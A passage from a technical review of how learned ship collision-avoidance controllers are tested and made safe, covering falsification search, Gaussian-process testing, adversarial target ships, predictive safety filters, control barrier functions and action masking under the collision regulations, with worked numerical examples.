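This restriction applies only once the encounter begins. Before then, the target ship may turn freely and could turn onto a collision course at short range. If the ships close at 10.6 m/s, as in the worked example, they cover about 1.4 km in the 135 seconds that own ship has for its turn. An encounter that begins at a shorter distance could end in a collision before the deadline. A tester should therefore check for each failure whether any reasonable manoeuvre would have prevented it.

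### Training on the failures

Müller and colleagues ran the search throughout training. In each round, they searched from 16 new starting situations and added the resulting scenarios to a pool of 1,024, replacing the oldest. The policy trained on scenarios drawn at random from this pool.

The team trained four versions of the controller, an ordinary one on random scenarios and one with each of the three optimisers, using ten random seeds for each version. They then tested all the policies on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 scenarios from the search. The table shows the averages for the ordinary and CMA-ES versions.

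| Measure | Ordinary, random scenarios | CMA-ES, random scenarios | Ordinary, falsifying scenarios | CMA-ES, falsifying scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own ship had to give way | 21.0% | 37.6% | 66.1% | 49.8% |
| Complied, vacuous cases included | 95.7% | 96.3% | 57.6% | about 87% |
| Complied, vacuous cases excluded | 78.3% | 90.0% | 35.9% | 73.3% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 45.6% | 26% to 31% | 26% to 31% |

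The ordinary policy broke the rule in almost two thirds of the falsifying scenarios in which it had to give way. Its output margins cluster around −20 seconds. According to the team, these are runs in which own ship attempted no manoeuvre and kept heading for the goal. This fits the worked example, where a ship that has not turned has a margin of −23.3 seconds.

Training on falsifying scenarios clearly improved compliance in give-way encounters, and the improvement held across the ten seeds. The choice of optimiser made little difference, since the other two versions complied in 89.8% and 89.2% of give-way encounters in the random set.

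The gain almost disappears if one counts violations per run. In the random set, the ordinary policy broke the rule in 4.3% of all runs and the CMA-ES policy in 3.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. An operator who expects similar traffic would therefore see nearly the same number of violations per voyage with either policy. The CMA-ES policy handled its encounters better but got into nearly twice as many. The team sees the higher share of runs with encounters as a sign that own ship interacts with traffic according to the rules more often. That may be true, but a ship that moves early enough to prevent an encounter also behaves well, and it would count as vacuously compliant.

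The CMA-ES policy also has a large advantage per run in the falsifying set, where it broke the rule in about 13% of runs, compared with about 42% for the ordinary policy.

Neither figure measures how the finished policies would perform against a new search, and a search aimed directly at one of them would probably produce a lower compliance rate than either figure in the table. The team drew the falsifying test scenarios from the training pools of all 30 falsification-trained policies, at many stages of training. When one of these policies is tested, about one scenario in 30 comes from its own training, and most of the rest come from searches against the other 29. The optimiser never searched for weaknesses in the ordinary policy, so the 35.9% shows that scenarios that exposed faults in one policy can also expose faults in another.

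A developer who trains a policy on scenarios found by one search method should test it with a different method, because the policy may have learned to handle only the kind of scenario that the first method tends to find.

### What compliance cost

Despite this improvement, own ship reached its goal in fewer runs on random scenarios. The share fell from 75.1% to 45.6% with CMA-ES, and the other two optimisers gave similar results. Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since the new policies make larger evasive turns in crossings and when overtaking.

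Part of the fall may come from the time limit. Own ship has 20 minutes to cover about 10 km, and the reward penalises speeds above 10 m/s. At that speed, the direct route takes nearly 17 minutes, which leaves time for a detour of about 2 km. In practice, arriving five minutes late after a proper give-way manoeuvre would be acceptable. A run also ends when the two safety zones touch, which is a much more serious failure. The published results do not separate these failures from late arrivals, so the fall is hard to judge.

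The comparison also favours the ordinary policy because the team tuned the training settings over 90 runs with random scenarios, then used the same settings for the other three versions. Separate tuning, or a different balance between the goal reward and the rule penalty, might help those versions reach the goal more often.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement required an optimiser, because the experiment does not include a policy trained on random failures for comparison. The ordinary policy failed in 4.3% of random runs, so a developer could find a failure about once in 23 runs by drawing scenarios at random. The search may need up to 320 runs for each failure. The team argues, reasonably, that the search is worthwhile when failures are rare, because the computation it needs per scenario stays about the same. At one failure in 10,000 runs, random drawing would need far more computation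 than the search.

All the results come from a simple ship model with a position, a heading, a forward speed and a turning rate. The policy sets the forward and turning accelerations directly and receives exact information about the target ship. The model leaves out sideways drift in turns, rudder and propeller delays, wind, current and waves. A failure in this model may disappear on a real hull, for instance because water resistance slows the ship in a turn. More worryingly, a real ship may fail in an encounter that the model handled well, because it starts to turn later and drifts outwards. The simple model makes thousands of searches possible, so it would be sensible to search with it and then repeat both the failures and the narrow successes in a detailed simulator.

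### Estimating the margin between tests

Falsification alone stops when it finds a failure or runs out of time. In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben and colleagues (2022) tried to draw a definite conclusion from a search that finds no failures. They tested a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel against formulas for safety distance, mission completion and the collision regulations.

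The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the margin of untested scenarios from tested ones and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The method next simulates a scenario where the estimated margin is low or the uncertainty is high. Testing stops when a run breaks a requirement, or when the model covers the whole range of scenarios to a chosen level of confidence.

Suppose the target ship's speed is the only thing that varies. Runs at 4 and 6 m/s gave margins of 12 and 10 seconds, and the tester wants to know about 5 m/s. A common form of the model assumes that the margins at speeds x and x′ have the correlation

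exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the distance over which margins stay similar. Let the model expect a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 10 seconds before any tests.

| Assumed ℓ | Estimate at 5 m/s | Standard deviation | Estimate minus two standard deviations | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 12.1 s | 1.7 s | +8.6 s | accept without a run |
| 0.5 m/s | 3.0 s | 9.8 s | −16.6 s | run the simulation |

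The same two test results lead to opposite decisions depending on how smoothly the model assumes the margin varies. When the method stops without finding a failure, its conclusion that untested scenarios probably meet the requirement therefore depends on that assumption. The method can estimate the smoothness parameter ℓ, but only from scenarios it has already run.

A small change in an encounter can cause a large change in the safety margin. For example, software that separates head-on from crossing encounters at a fixed angle may choose different manoeuvres for two almost identical encounters. A learned policy has no explicit boundary of this kind but can still change its behaviour abruptly. A smooth model fitted to test results may therefore miss a narrow region of failures between two successful tests.

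A claim about the whole range of scenarios needs a stricter confidence limit than a claim about a single scenario. If each of many untested scenarios separately has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement, the chance that all of them do can be much lower.

Still, Torben and colleagues report that they reached the required coverage in a feasible time and found failures that would have been hard to detect by hand or by brute force. The approach suits scenarios with a few parameters, such as the target ship's initial speed, course and position. Covering the 160 inputs in Müller and colleagues' search would be much harder, because even ten values for each input would give 10¹⁶⁰ combinations.

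### Target ships that learn to cause collisions

An optimiser starts from scratch for each new scenario. A tester can instead use reinforcement learning to train the target ship, rewarding it for making own ship fail. The trained adversary reacts to own ship's actions and can be reused in other encounters.

Adaptive stress testing, the usual form of this idea, looks for failures that are also likely. It tries to maximise

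Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂) × … × Pr(xₙ), subject to a failure at the end,

where each x is one thing that the adversary does and Pr is its probability in ordinary traffic. Suppose that in any minute a ship turns slightly with probability 0.09 and sharply with probability 0.01. A collision that takes two slight turns is then 81 times as likely as one that takes two sharp turns, if everything else is equal, and the first is more useful to know about. (The product is the probability of one particular track. It is not the controller's failure rate, which would have to include every track that ends in a failure.)

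The reward usually adds the logarithm of each action's probability, which penalises unlikely actions. It also subtracts the remaining distance between the ships if a run ends without a collision, so that the adversary gets a higher reward for a near miss than for a wide one.

Norwegian researchers have applied the method to the collision-avoidance systems of ferries. Hjelmeland and colleagues studied a small passenger ferry in *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022), and Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel studied an autonomous electric ferry in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*.

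The adversary in Hjelmeland and colleagues' study chose the target ship's accelerations at short, fixed intervals. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method found collisions but can produce unrealistic tracks, in which the target ship keeps steering at own ship or makes violent manoeuvres close by. A real ship would rarely do that, so a developer can too easily dismiss the result.

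Sitorus and colleagues give the adversary coarser control. It steers two target ships by choosing up to five intermediate waypoints for each. Each waypoint can be no more than 30° off the current leg, and the adversary chooses the next one only when the ship has come within 300 m of the last. The ships must keep advancing towards their destinations, and a penalty for large changes of angle makes their tracks smoother. The team added the second target ship because an earlier version with one had produced only near misses.

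The system under test was a simple rule-based collision-avoidance program that turns own ship to starboard by a fixed angle at half throttle. It responds only to the target ship with the highest risk score, even if both target ships are dangerous. The team already knew about this weakness and wanted to see whether the adversary could exploit it. After 10 million training decisions, own ship collided in 68 of the 100 traffic situations used for training.

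This is a good test of the search method, but the 68% cannot be used as a failure rate in real traffic. The reward explicitly favours interception courses, especially early in a run. Unlike in Müller and colleagues' search, the target ships also have no duty to give way or stand on, so they may be at fault in some of the collisions. The smoothness penalty is a weak substitute for real probabilities, because a smooth track straight towards another ship is still unusual.

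The result suggests a weakness to look for in learned controllers. A policy that observes only the nearest ship in each direction, or that mostly encountered one ship at a time in training, might react to one ship and turn into the path of another. Sitorus and colleagues did not test a learned controller, so this is only a plausible guess. Their adversary needs only the inputs and outputs of the system under test, so a tester could replace the simple program with a neural network, though the adversary might need more training to be effective against it.

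### When the search finds nothing

Sitorus and colleagues' experiment also shows why an unsuccessful search does not prove that a controller is safe. Their adversary caused no collision in 32 of the 100 situations, although own ship had the same weakness in all of them. A collision may have been impossible in some of those 32. The team also trained an adversary without memory, which chooses each waypoint from the current observation alone, and it caused collisions in only 58 situations. In at least ten situations, therefore, the first adversary caused a collision and the one without memory did not. Anyone who had used only the weaker adversary might have thought those situations were safe.

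An optimiser relies on the margin falling as it gets closer to a failure. Suppose a policy fails only when the target ship's speed lies within a particular 0.1 m/s range and its heading within a particular 1° range, while the tester allows speeds across 10 m/s and headings across 60°. The failures then occupy one part in 6,000 of the search space. If the margin decreases gradually towards that region, a search may find it in a few dozen runs. If the policy behaves normally right up to the region's edge, the margin cannot guide the search, which is then no better than random guessing. With 320 random guesses, the chance of finding the failure is about 5%.

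The confidence bounds for random testing do not help here either, because the optimiser's runs are not a random sample of traffic.

A proof of safety would have to cover every scenario in the stated range, including every sequence of target-ship manoeuvres. Even then, the proof would hold only for the simulated ship and the rules in the formula. For example, a policy can satisfy a formula that omits shallow water and still run aground.

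A tester can measure how good the search is by planting known faults in copies of the controller and counting how many the search finds. One copy might, for example, ignore every target ship between 40° and 50° off the bow. If the search finds 19 out of 20 planted faults but no failures in the real controller, that is some evidence that the real controller follows the collision rules, though it mainly helps rule out faults that resemble the planted ones.

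Glomsrud et al. (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, argue that simulation-based testing needs to be accompanied by formal evidence. In contract-based design, each part of a system has a contract that lists assumptions about its surroundings and what the part must guarantee when they hold. A contract for a learned policy might assume that the sensors detect every ship within 5 km and that no target ship turns onto a collision course within 2 km. The policy would then have to guarantee a 20° turn within 75 seconds of a persistent crossing. Falsification can search for violations of the guarantee within those assumptions, and each failure it finds is a definite counterexample. The assumptions need separate evidence from sensor trials and traffic records, since no search inside the simulator can show that real ships will satisfy them.

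## Filters that correct unsafe commands at run time

A safety filter checks each command from the policy before it reaches the propeller and rudder. It passes on safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. If engineers can show that the filter stops unsafe commands, they do not have to show that a network with thousands of parameters produces a safe command in every encounter. The safety claim then depends on the filter's ship model, its sensor data and its assumptions about other ships, which engineers can write down and test separately.

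### From the proposed command to the corrected one

A predictive safety filter looks for a plan that keeps the ship safe for some time ahead. Vaaler and colleagues built what they describe as the first one for a learned ship controller and tested it on a simulated CyberShip II. In each control cycle:

1. The policy proposes a command u_RL, which consists of a forward thrust and a turning moment.
2. The filter takes the ship's present state and uses the ship model to predict its motion over N = 50 steps of 0.5 seconds, or 25 seconds in all.
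3. A solver searches for 50 commands that keep every predicted state safe and whose first command is as close as possible to u_RL.
4. The ship carries out the first command. The filter discards the other 49 and starts again from the next measured state.

As an optimisation problem, with x(i) for the predicted state after i steps and u(i) for the command at that step, this is

minimise ‖u(0) − u_RL‖² subject to

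x(0) = the present state,

x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)),

x(i) in X and u(i) in U for every step,

x(N) in X_f.

f is the ship model, and U contains the commands the ship can carry out, in this case thrusts from −0.2 to 2 N and moments of up to 0.15 N m in either direction. X contains the safe states, in which the ship's speeds are within limits and it is far enough from every obstacle. The last line applies to the end of the plan.

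The filter keeps own ship at least 5 m plus the target ship's length from the middle of each target ship. It detects fixed obstacles with 180 simulated laser beams and draws a circle with an 8 m radius around each of the nearest detected points, up to 100 points. Own ship has to stay 5 m outside these circles.

The size of a change depends on how the designer weights its parts. Vaaler and colleagues use

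(change in thrust / 2.2 N)² + 0.01 (change in moment / 0.3 N m)².

By this measure, going from no turning moment to the maximum counts the same as reducing the thrust by 0.11 N. The filter therefore usually steers around an obstacle and seldom slows down. The team chose this to keep the ship moving towards its goal.

The solver took less than 10 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for a ship. A real installation would also need a limit on solution time, since difficult encounters may take longer to solve.

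Whether 25 seconds is a long horizon depends on the ship. With the published drag values, CyberShip II reaches about 0.58 m/s at full thrust, so it travels at most about 14.5 m in that time, or 11 to 12 ship lengths. By the usual scaling rules for model ships, 25 seconds for the model corresponds to about three and a half minutes for the full-sized supply ship. A 25-second horizon would therefore be much too short for the full-sized ship.

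### The terminal safe set

Suppose a ship approaches a breakwater at 5 m/s and can decelerate at no more than 0.05 m/s², so it needs 250 m to stop. A filter that checks only the next 25 seconds accepts full speed ahead as long as some plan avoids the breakwater for that long. Under full braking the ship covers 109 m in 25 seconds, so the filter first intervenes about 109 m from the breakwater, and the ship hits it at 3.75 m/s.

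The terminal safe set X_f prevents this. It is a control invariant set, meaning that a known, simple control law can keep the ship safe and within the set indefinitely from any state in it. In the example, the set could contain all states in which the distance to the breakwater is at least v²/(2 × 0.05), the distance needed to stop from speed v. After 25 seconds of braking, the ship still moves at 3.75 m/s and needs another 141 m to stop, so the filter now has to start braking at 250 m.

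The set also ensures that the filter can always find a safe plan, provided it has one at the start and the ship and its surroundings behave exactly as predicted. At each later step, the filter can take the previous safe plan, drop its first command, and add one command from the simple control law at the end, which gives another safe plan.

In Vaaler and colleagues' version, own ship must end the plan an extra distance d_f away from all obstacles, with speeds ν that satisfy νᵀPν ≤ 1. They calculate the matrix P so that the simple control law can keep the ship within d_f of its final position.

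### Tests on the simulated CyberShip II

The team trained PPO policies with and without the filter and tested each in 100 random scenarios per case. The first case had eight fixed obstacles around a 500 m path. The second had five fixed and five moving obstacles, and the third added current and random forces. For the Trondheim Fjord scenarios, the team trained the policies for 2 million steps instead of 1 million.

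The last column of the table below gives the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, calculated here assuming that all runs are independent.

| Test, 100 runs each | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fixed and moving obstacles | 4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| The same with disturbances | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Trondheim crossing | 17 | 0 | 0.000007 |

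In the third row, all five collisions happened in the 100 runs without the filter, and none in the 100 runs with it. If the filter made no difference, the chance of all five falling in the unfiltered runs would be about 3%. Counting the opposite result as well gives a p-value of about 6%. The difference between 95 and 100 successes is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, while the difference in the Trondheim crossing clearly is. The first three cases together had 11 collisions in 300 unfiltered runs and none with the filter, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The filtered policies were therefore probably safer in the random scenarios too, although no single case proves it.

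The filtered policy also collided once in the Ørland-Agdenes scenario and twice among the islands of Sørbuøya. That makes 3 collisions in 300 fjord runs, which is still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 3%.

The comparison favours the filtered policy because the filter received the exact position, shape and velocity of every target ship, while the unfiltered policy had only distance measurements and no obstacle velocities. The team acknowledges this and explains that more inputs would probably have slowed training. Some of the 17 avoided collisions may therefore be due to better information rather than to filtering. A fairer test would add an unfiltered policy with the same information as the filter.

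During training with fixed obstacles, the filter prevented every collision, while the unfiltered policy crashed in about 40% of episodes over the first 200,000 steps. With moving obstacles, some collisions occurred when the filter received only laser measurements, but they stopped once it received the target ships' positions and velocities.

A filter that works during training is useful beyond the final test results, because a team that wants to continue training on a real vessel cannot accept a crash in four out of ten runs.

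### With the filter switched off

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid obstacles by itself, because it never experiences a collision. Vaaler and colleagues tried two penalties to prevent this. One grows as laser measurements show obstacles closer to the ship. The other is proportional to the size of the filter's correction. They trained a policy with each combination of these penalties, then switched the filter off and tested it in 100 random scenarios with fixed obstacles.

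| Penalties during training | Runs without a collision, filter off |
|---|---|
| Closeness and correction | 99% |
| Closeness only | 99% |
| Correction only | 94% |
| Neither | 23% |

The policy without either penalty would have looked perfectly safe in any test with the filter on. If the filter's computer failed at sea, the vessel would collide in about three out of four such scenarios. An assessor should therefore also ask for results with the filter off. The assessor should ask how many corrections the filter makes in normal operation and how large they are, because frequent large corrections show that safety depends almost entirely on the filter.

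The team also concludes that the closeness penalty is better than the correction penalty for training the controller to avoid obstacles. That is plausible, but the difference between one collision and six, in 100 runs each, has a p-value of about 0.12, so the experiment is inconclusive.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The argument for permanent safety assumes that the prediction is correct, but in the Ørland-Agdenes collision it was wrong. A target ship was crossing ahead of own ship at a safe distance. The filter always assumes that a target ship will hold its course and speed, but this one followed its recorded track and turned to starboard, towards own ship. By then the two were too close for own ship to avoid a collision with the thrust it had. A real crew might have seen own ship and not made that turn, but a filter should also handle cases where the crew does turn.

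The terminal condition gives less protection against moving traffic than it seems to, because it compares own ship's final planned position only with the target ships' predicted positions at that moment. Own ship may be able to stay near that position, but a target ship that keeps moving can still hit it ten seconds later.

The second weakness is that the distance limits are soft constraints. With hard constraints, the solver returns no command when no safe plan exists, but the ship still needs one. A soft constraint replaces "distance ≥ 5 m" with "distance ≥ 5 m − s" and penalizes the slack s, so the solver can always return a plan. This is sensible, but the plan breaks the safety limit whenever s is above zero. If the penalty is too small, the solver may return such a plan even when a safe one exists. An operator should record every use of slack, because the safety guarantee does not hold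 at those times.

The solver is also approximate. To save time, it uses "real-time iteration", which improves the previous solution by one step per cycle instead of iterating until the solution is exact. This works well when the situation changes gradually, but a sudden change, such as an obstacle appearing from behind an island, can leave the solution inaccurate for a few cycles.

The third weakness is the terminal safe set, which Vaaler and colleagues calculate using a linear approximation of the ship's equations around full speed ahead. The approximation leaves out nonlinear damping, which makes up almost 80% of the ship's forward drag at that speed. This is safe for forward motion, because the real ship slows down faster than the simplified one. The team says that this does not hold for turning, so the set may have to be smaller. They recommend checking the set against the full equations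 and shrinking it until it passes, but do not report having done so. The choice of full speed is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the set, since a ship that keeps moving at full speed does not stay within a fixed distance of any point.

Finally, the filter depends on its sensors. In the simulation, it knows own ship's state and the target ships' velocities exactly, but it estimates the disturbance forces with a disturbance observer. Vaaler and colleagues leave measurement noise, modelling errors and sensor failures to future work.

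Some runs failed without a collision. Because own ship has to stay 13 m from every detected point, the filter keeps it out of any passage less than 26 m wide, about 20 times the model ship's length. Among the islands of Sørbuøya, own ship sometimes got stuck where it would have had to turn back to get out. In one Trondheim run, it tried to pass ahead of a crossing ship, failed, and travelled beside it for several hundred metres. These runs count as collision-free, but a ship that cannot get out of another ship's way for several hundred metres is a hazard to other traffic.

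The filter also intervenes late because it makes the smallest possible change to the present command. It leaves the policy's commands unchanged until the last step at which it can still prevent a violation. This would be harmless if the model were perfect, but with an imperfect model the ship has by then used up most of the room it would need to correct an error. Late intervention also conflicts with the collision regulations, which require early and substantial action. The filter does not include these regulations, so in a head-on meeting it may well turn own ship to port if that is the smaller change. Preventing such a turn requires restricting the actions themselves.

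### Leaving room for prediction errors

A robust predictive filter allows for errors by increasing the required distance over the course of the plan:

distance at step i ≥ d_safe + e(i),

where e(i) is the largest error that the designer expects in the prediction i steps ahead. Vaaler and colleagues name such a filter as the next step for their work.

The following example uses their 26 kg model ship. It assumes that the filter does not account for a constant force of 0.1 N, which is 5% of the maximum thrust, and that the measured speed of a target ship is wrong by 0.1 m/s. For simplicity, it ignores drag and the target ship's length.

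| Time ahead | Error from the force | Error from the target's speed | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.05 m | 0.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 15 s | 0.4 m | 1.5 m | 6.9 m |
| 25 s | 1.2 m | 2.5 m | 8.7 m |

The ship can correct part of its own drift as it moves, and a robust filter can include these corrections in its calculation so that e(i) stops growing. The ship cannot correct the target ship's motion in this way.

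The guarantee then holds for all errors up to the assumed size. Choosing that size is difficult because a strong gust breaks the guarantee if the limit is too low, and the filter finds no safe plan even in ordinary traffic if it is too high. Allowing for every possible manoeuvre of a target ship makes a safe plan even harder to find. A ship with a top speed of 5 m/s could be anywhere within 125 m of its present position after 25 seconds, and within 1 km after 200 seconds. In a fairway 300 m wide, a filter that avoided the whole area would soon leave its own vessel with nowhere to go.

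### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the long prediction with a condition on what happens now. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_RL‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −k h.

The condition limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. As a result, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−kt), so a ship that starts in a safe state stays in one. Because the problem contains only one command, a computer can solve it very quickly.

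Finding a valid h is the hard part. In the breakwater example, suppose h is the ship's distance to the breakwater. With k = 0.1 per second, the condition allows a speed of up to 0.1h. At 5 m/s, the filter first intervenes 50 m from the breakwater, where the ship would have to slow by 0.5 m/s every second, ten times what it can do. The safety guarantee holds only if a suitable command always exists, and here it does not. A better choice is h = distance − v²/(2 × 0.05), which subtracts the distance the ship needs to stop.

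Trende and Ögren (2026), in *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat*, construct a function of this kind for a boat that avoids obstacles by turning. They assume that the boat keeps a constant speed U and has a smallest turning radius r. The filter treats an obstacle as everything beyond a straight line and uses

h = distance to the line − boat's radius − b,

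where b is the room that the boat needs to complete its turn. If the line stands still, b = r(1 − cos β), where β is the angle through which the boat must turn to run parallel to the line. Their boat, Evolo, travels at 5 m/s with a turning radius of 10 m. Heading straight for the line (β = 90°), it needs 10 m, and at a shallow angle of 30° it needs only 1.3 m.

If the line approaches at speed w, the boat has to turn further, until it moves away as fast as the line follows. With γ = arcsin(w/U) for the additional angle, and angles in radians,

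b = r(cos γ − cos β) + (w/U) r(β + γ).

If the line approaches at 1 m/s, the 10 m increases to 13.3 m. The formula has no solution if the line moves faster than the boat, because the boat cannot escape. The guarantee also holds only if the obstacle's velocity is constant.

A straight line exaggerates the size of a round obstacle, so the filter tries 12 angles for the line and picks the one that changes the command least. In simulations of a slower boat that had to cross the track of a moving obstacle, this reduced the average delay to 6.8 seconds, compared with 10.3 seconds when the line was always perpendicular to the shortest connection. Two earlier barrier methods caused average delays of more than 33 seconds. The new filter prevented all collisions with obstacles slower than the boat.

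The boat's closest distance to the obstacle averaged only about 0.1 m, which no one would accept at sea. Trende and Ögren argue that a filter with a small, known clearance is still useful because the designer can add a suitable margin for model errors, whereas a more cautious filter's clearance is hard to predict. Their argument is convincing if someone has measured the model errors, which they leave for later work.

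In sea trials, Evolo stayed further from the obstacles than in simulation, probably because its steering responded differently from the model. This mismatch could as easily have brought the boat closer to them, for instance if it had turned more slowly than the model predicted. The tests used one obstacle at a time, and the filter does not yet include the collision regulations.

### Assuming the worst of other vessels

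The filters so far assume that other ships hold course and speed. Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, assume instead that every other vessel does the most dangerous thing it can. They use

h = (distance between the vessels)² − (15 m)²,

and split its rate of change into a part due to own ship's command and a part due to the other vessel's. The filter replaces the second part with its lowest possible value, then chooses a command for own ship that still satisfies the barrier condition. It has to know where the other vessel is and how fast it can move and turn, but not what it intends to do.

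Two boats that meet head-on, each with a top speed of 2 m/s, can close at up to 4 m/s. With k = 1 per second, as in the study, the condition allows a closing speed of (d² − 225)/(2d) at distance d. This limit stays above 4 m/s until the boats are 19.5 m apart, so the filter does nothing before then. At 16 m the limit is just under 1 m/s. Because the other boat may still be approaching at 2 m/s, own boat must already be moving away at about 1 m/s. At full closing speed, the boats go from 19.5 m to 16 m apart in less than a second.

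The filter's model allows such a sudden change because it leaves out momentum and treats thrust as if it set the speed directly. Paine and colleagues chose this simple model because own ship usually lacks detailed information about the dynamics of other vessels.

They tested the filter in a simulated "joust", in which up to four boats start on the edge of a circle 64 m across and all head for the opposite side at 1 to 2 m/s. Each version of the controller went through 100,000 encounters. The rule-based behaviours in the table steer according to the collision regulations.

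| Controller | Approaches below 10 m | Collisions (below 3 m) | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based behaviours | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Filter | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The drop from 34 collisions to none is far too large to be due to chance. The combination also had the fewest near misses and the least delay. The rule-based behaviours resolve most conflicts early, and the filter handles the rest. This is a good argument for using a filter as a final safeguard for a policy that already avoids collisions well.

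But the 174 near misses in the second row show that the filter did not always keep the boats 15 m apart, as it should. It measures from a point 2 m ahead of each boat's pivot point, but even with that offset the distance should never fall below 11 m. The filter uses slack variables, like the soft constraints described earlier, and the missing momentum probably contributed too. The large gap between the 15 m limit and the 3 m that counts as a collision prevented collisions. The simulated disturbances were also very mild, at 0.01 to 0.02 m/s, or no more than 2% of the boats' speed.

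On the water, three different uncrewed boats and a small crewed boat repeated the joust for an hour. The crewed boat's driver sometimes deliberately ignored the collision regulations and tried to drive straight across. There were no collisions, although the largest uncrewed boat once made several sharp turns and then turned around completely. An hour of trials can show that the method works on real boats but is far too short to establish a collision rate. Paine and colleagues also used the filter in trials of learned behaviours on large groups of boats. They report that the human supervisors felt less stressed, but they give no collision figures.

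### When the tracking data are wrong

A filter's calculation can be correct but rely on a wrong position estimate. Tracking software usually reports the uncertainty of its estimates, but this figure can be too small, for example when fog or rain makes a sensor less accurate than the software is configured for. Zhang and colleagues designed a control barrier function for this problem.

The tracker is a Kalman filter, which predicts each target ship's next measured position and then corrects its estimate when the measurement arrives. If the measurements are regularly further from the predictions than the reported uncertainty implies, that uncertainty is too small. The program estimates the actual uncertainty from these differences and uses an error region large enough to cover both the reported and the estimated uncertainty.

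This error region widens the range of directions in which own ship must not approach. For a target ship at distance d, with a safety radius R and position errors of up to e₁ along the line of sight and e₂ across it, the blocked angle on each side is

arctan(e₂ / (d − e₁)) + arcsin(R / (d − e₁)).

The team's safety radius is 2.2 m. At a distance of 10 m, a target ship blocks 12.7° on each side if it is perfectly known, and 20.5° with errors of up to 1 m in both directions. At 5 m, the same errors increase the angle from 26.1° to 47.4°.

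Blocking all these directions would make the filter too cautious in dense traffic, since a ship on a blocked course may still have time to brake or turn. The barrier function therefore permits an approach if

(closing speed)² ≤ c (sideways speed)² + 2aq²Δ + (Δ/T)².

The factor c depends on the blocked angle and the distance, and Δ is the remaining distance to the safety radius. The second term on the right accounts for own ship's ability to brake at a rate a, reduced by q if its bow does not point along the line of sight. The third term accounts for its ability to turn 90° in time T.

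Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition keeps own ship outside the safety radius of a single target ship at constant velocity. The proof assumes that some command always satisfies the condition, and that own ship is still on the safe side of the barrier each time new tracking data change the barrier's shape. In real traffic, both assumptions may fail when the filter matters most. With several target ships, the program may need slack again.

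The team tested one learned policy with three to ten target ships in a square 32 m wide, running 200 scenarios for each number of ships. The policy succeeded in 83.63% of runs without a filter, 88.00% with an older barrier function and 93.63% with the new one. With ten ships, the success rate was 68.5% with the older barrier function and 82.0% with the new one. In a sample run, the older filter found no permissible command from 2.7 seconds onwards, and own ship collided 1.2 seconds later. The new filter began correcting the course at 0.1 seconds, and the ship reached its goal safely. The new filter took 3.4 milliseconds per step on average.

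The improvement across 1,600 runs per version is solid evidence that the new filter helps in this simulator, but about one run in 16 still fails. Compliance with the rules for head-on meetings and give-way crossings improved only from 49.0% to 52.3%, even though the filter favours turns to starboard. The team's definition of compliance is strict, requiring an early, large and successful manoeuvre that ends with the ships passing on the correct side. But a controller that fails this test in almost half of these encounters would surprise other crews quite often.

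It is less certain how well the filter works when tracking is faulty. In a separate comparison of training methods, the team made the measurement errors ten times as large for three seconds and delayed the measurements by two seconds, without adjusting the tracker. It is unclear from the paper whether the filter comparison included these faults. They would be a hard test because a target ship moving at 1.2 m/s, about own ship's average speed, travels 2.4 m in two seconds, which is more than the safety radius.

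A larger error region also helps only with ships that the tracker has detected. If the radar misses a small wooden boat, the filter has no estimate from which to build a constraint, so it will allow a command that steers straight at the boat.

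## Restricting the controller to actions that obey the collision rules

The filters in the previous section correct a command after the policy has produced it, and most of them leave out the collision regulations. A supervisor can instead classify the encounter, work out which manoeuvres satisfy the formalised rules, and remove all other actions before the policy selects an action.

This technique is called action masking. The policy chooses from a finite list of actions and gives each one a probability π(a). The mask m(a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the notation that *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (2025) also uses. The policy then draws its action with the probability

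m(a) π(a) / (the sum of m(b) π(b) over all actions b).

Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 60% to a port turn, 30% to a medium starboard turn and 10% to a fast one. If the mask forbids the port turn, the probabilities of the two starboard turns rise to 75% and 25%. The controller then cannot choose the port turn, however strongly training favoured it.

### Six encounter states

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) built such a supervisor for a 175 m container ship that meets one other ship. The supervisor is always in one of six states.

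| State | What the policy may choose |
|---|---|
| No encounter | Any regular action |
| Stand on | Hold course and speed |
| Give way, crossing | Starboard turns that pass the check |
| Give way, head-on | Starboard turns that pass the check |
| Give way, overtaking | Turns that pass the check, to port if the target's course points further to starboard than own ship's, otherwise to starboard |
| Emergency | Nothing, because the emergency controller steers |

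The regular actions combine seven accelerations with seven turning rates: zero, and slow, medium and fast to each side.

The supervisor leaves the first state when the two ships are on a collision course and could meet within 420 seconds, and returns to it when the risk has gone. An emergency overrides every other state. A duty to give way overrides the duty to stand on, so the supervisor changes state if the target ship turns and own ship becomes the give-way vessel.

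### A crossing, turn by turn

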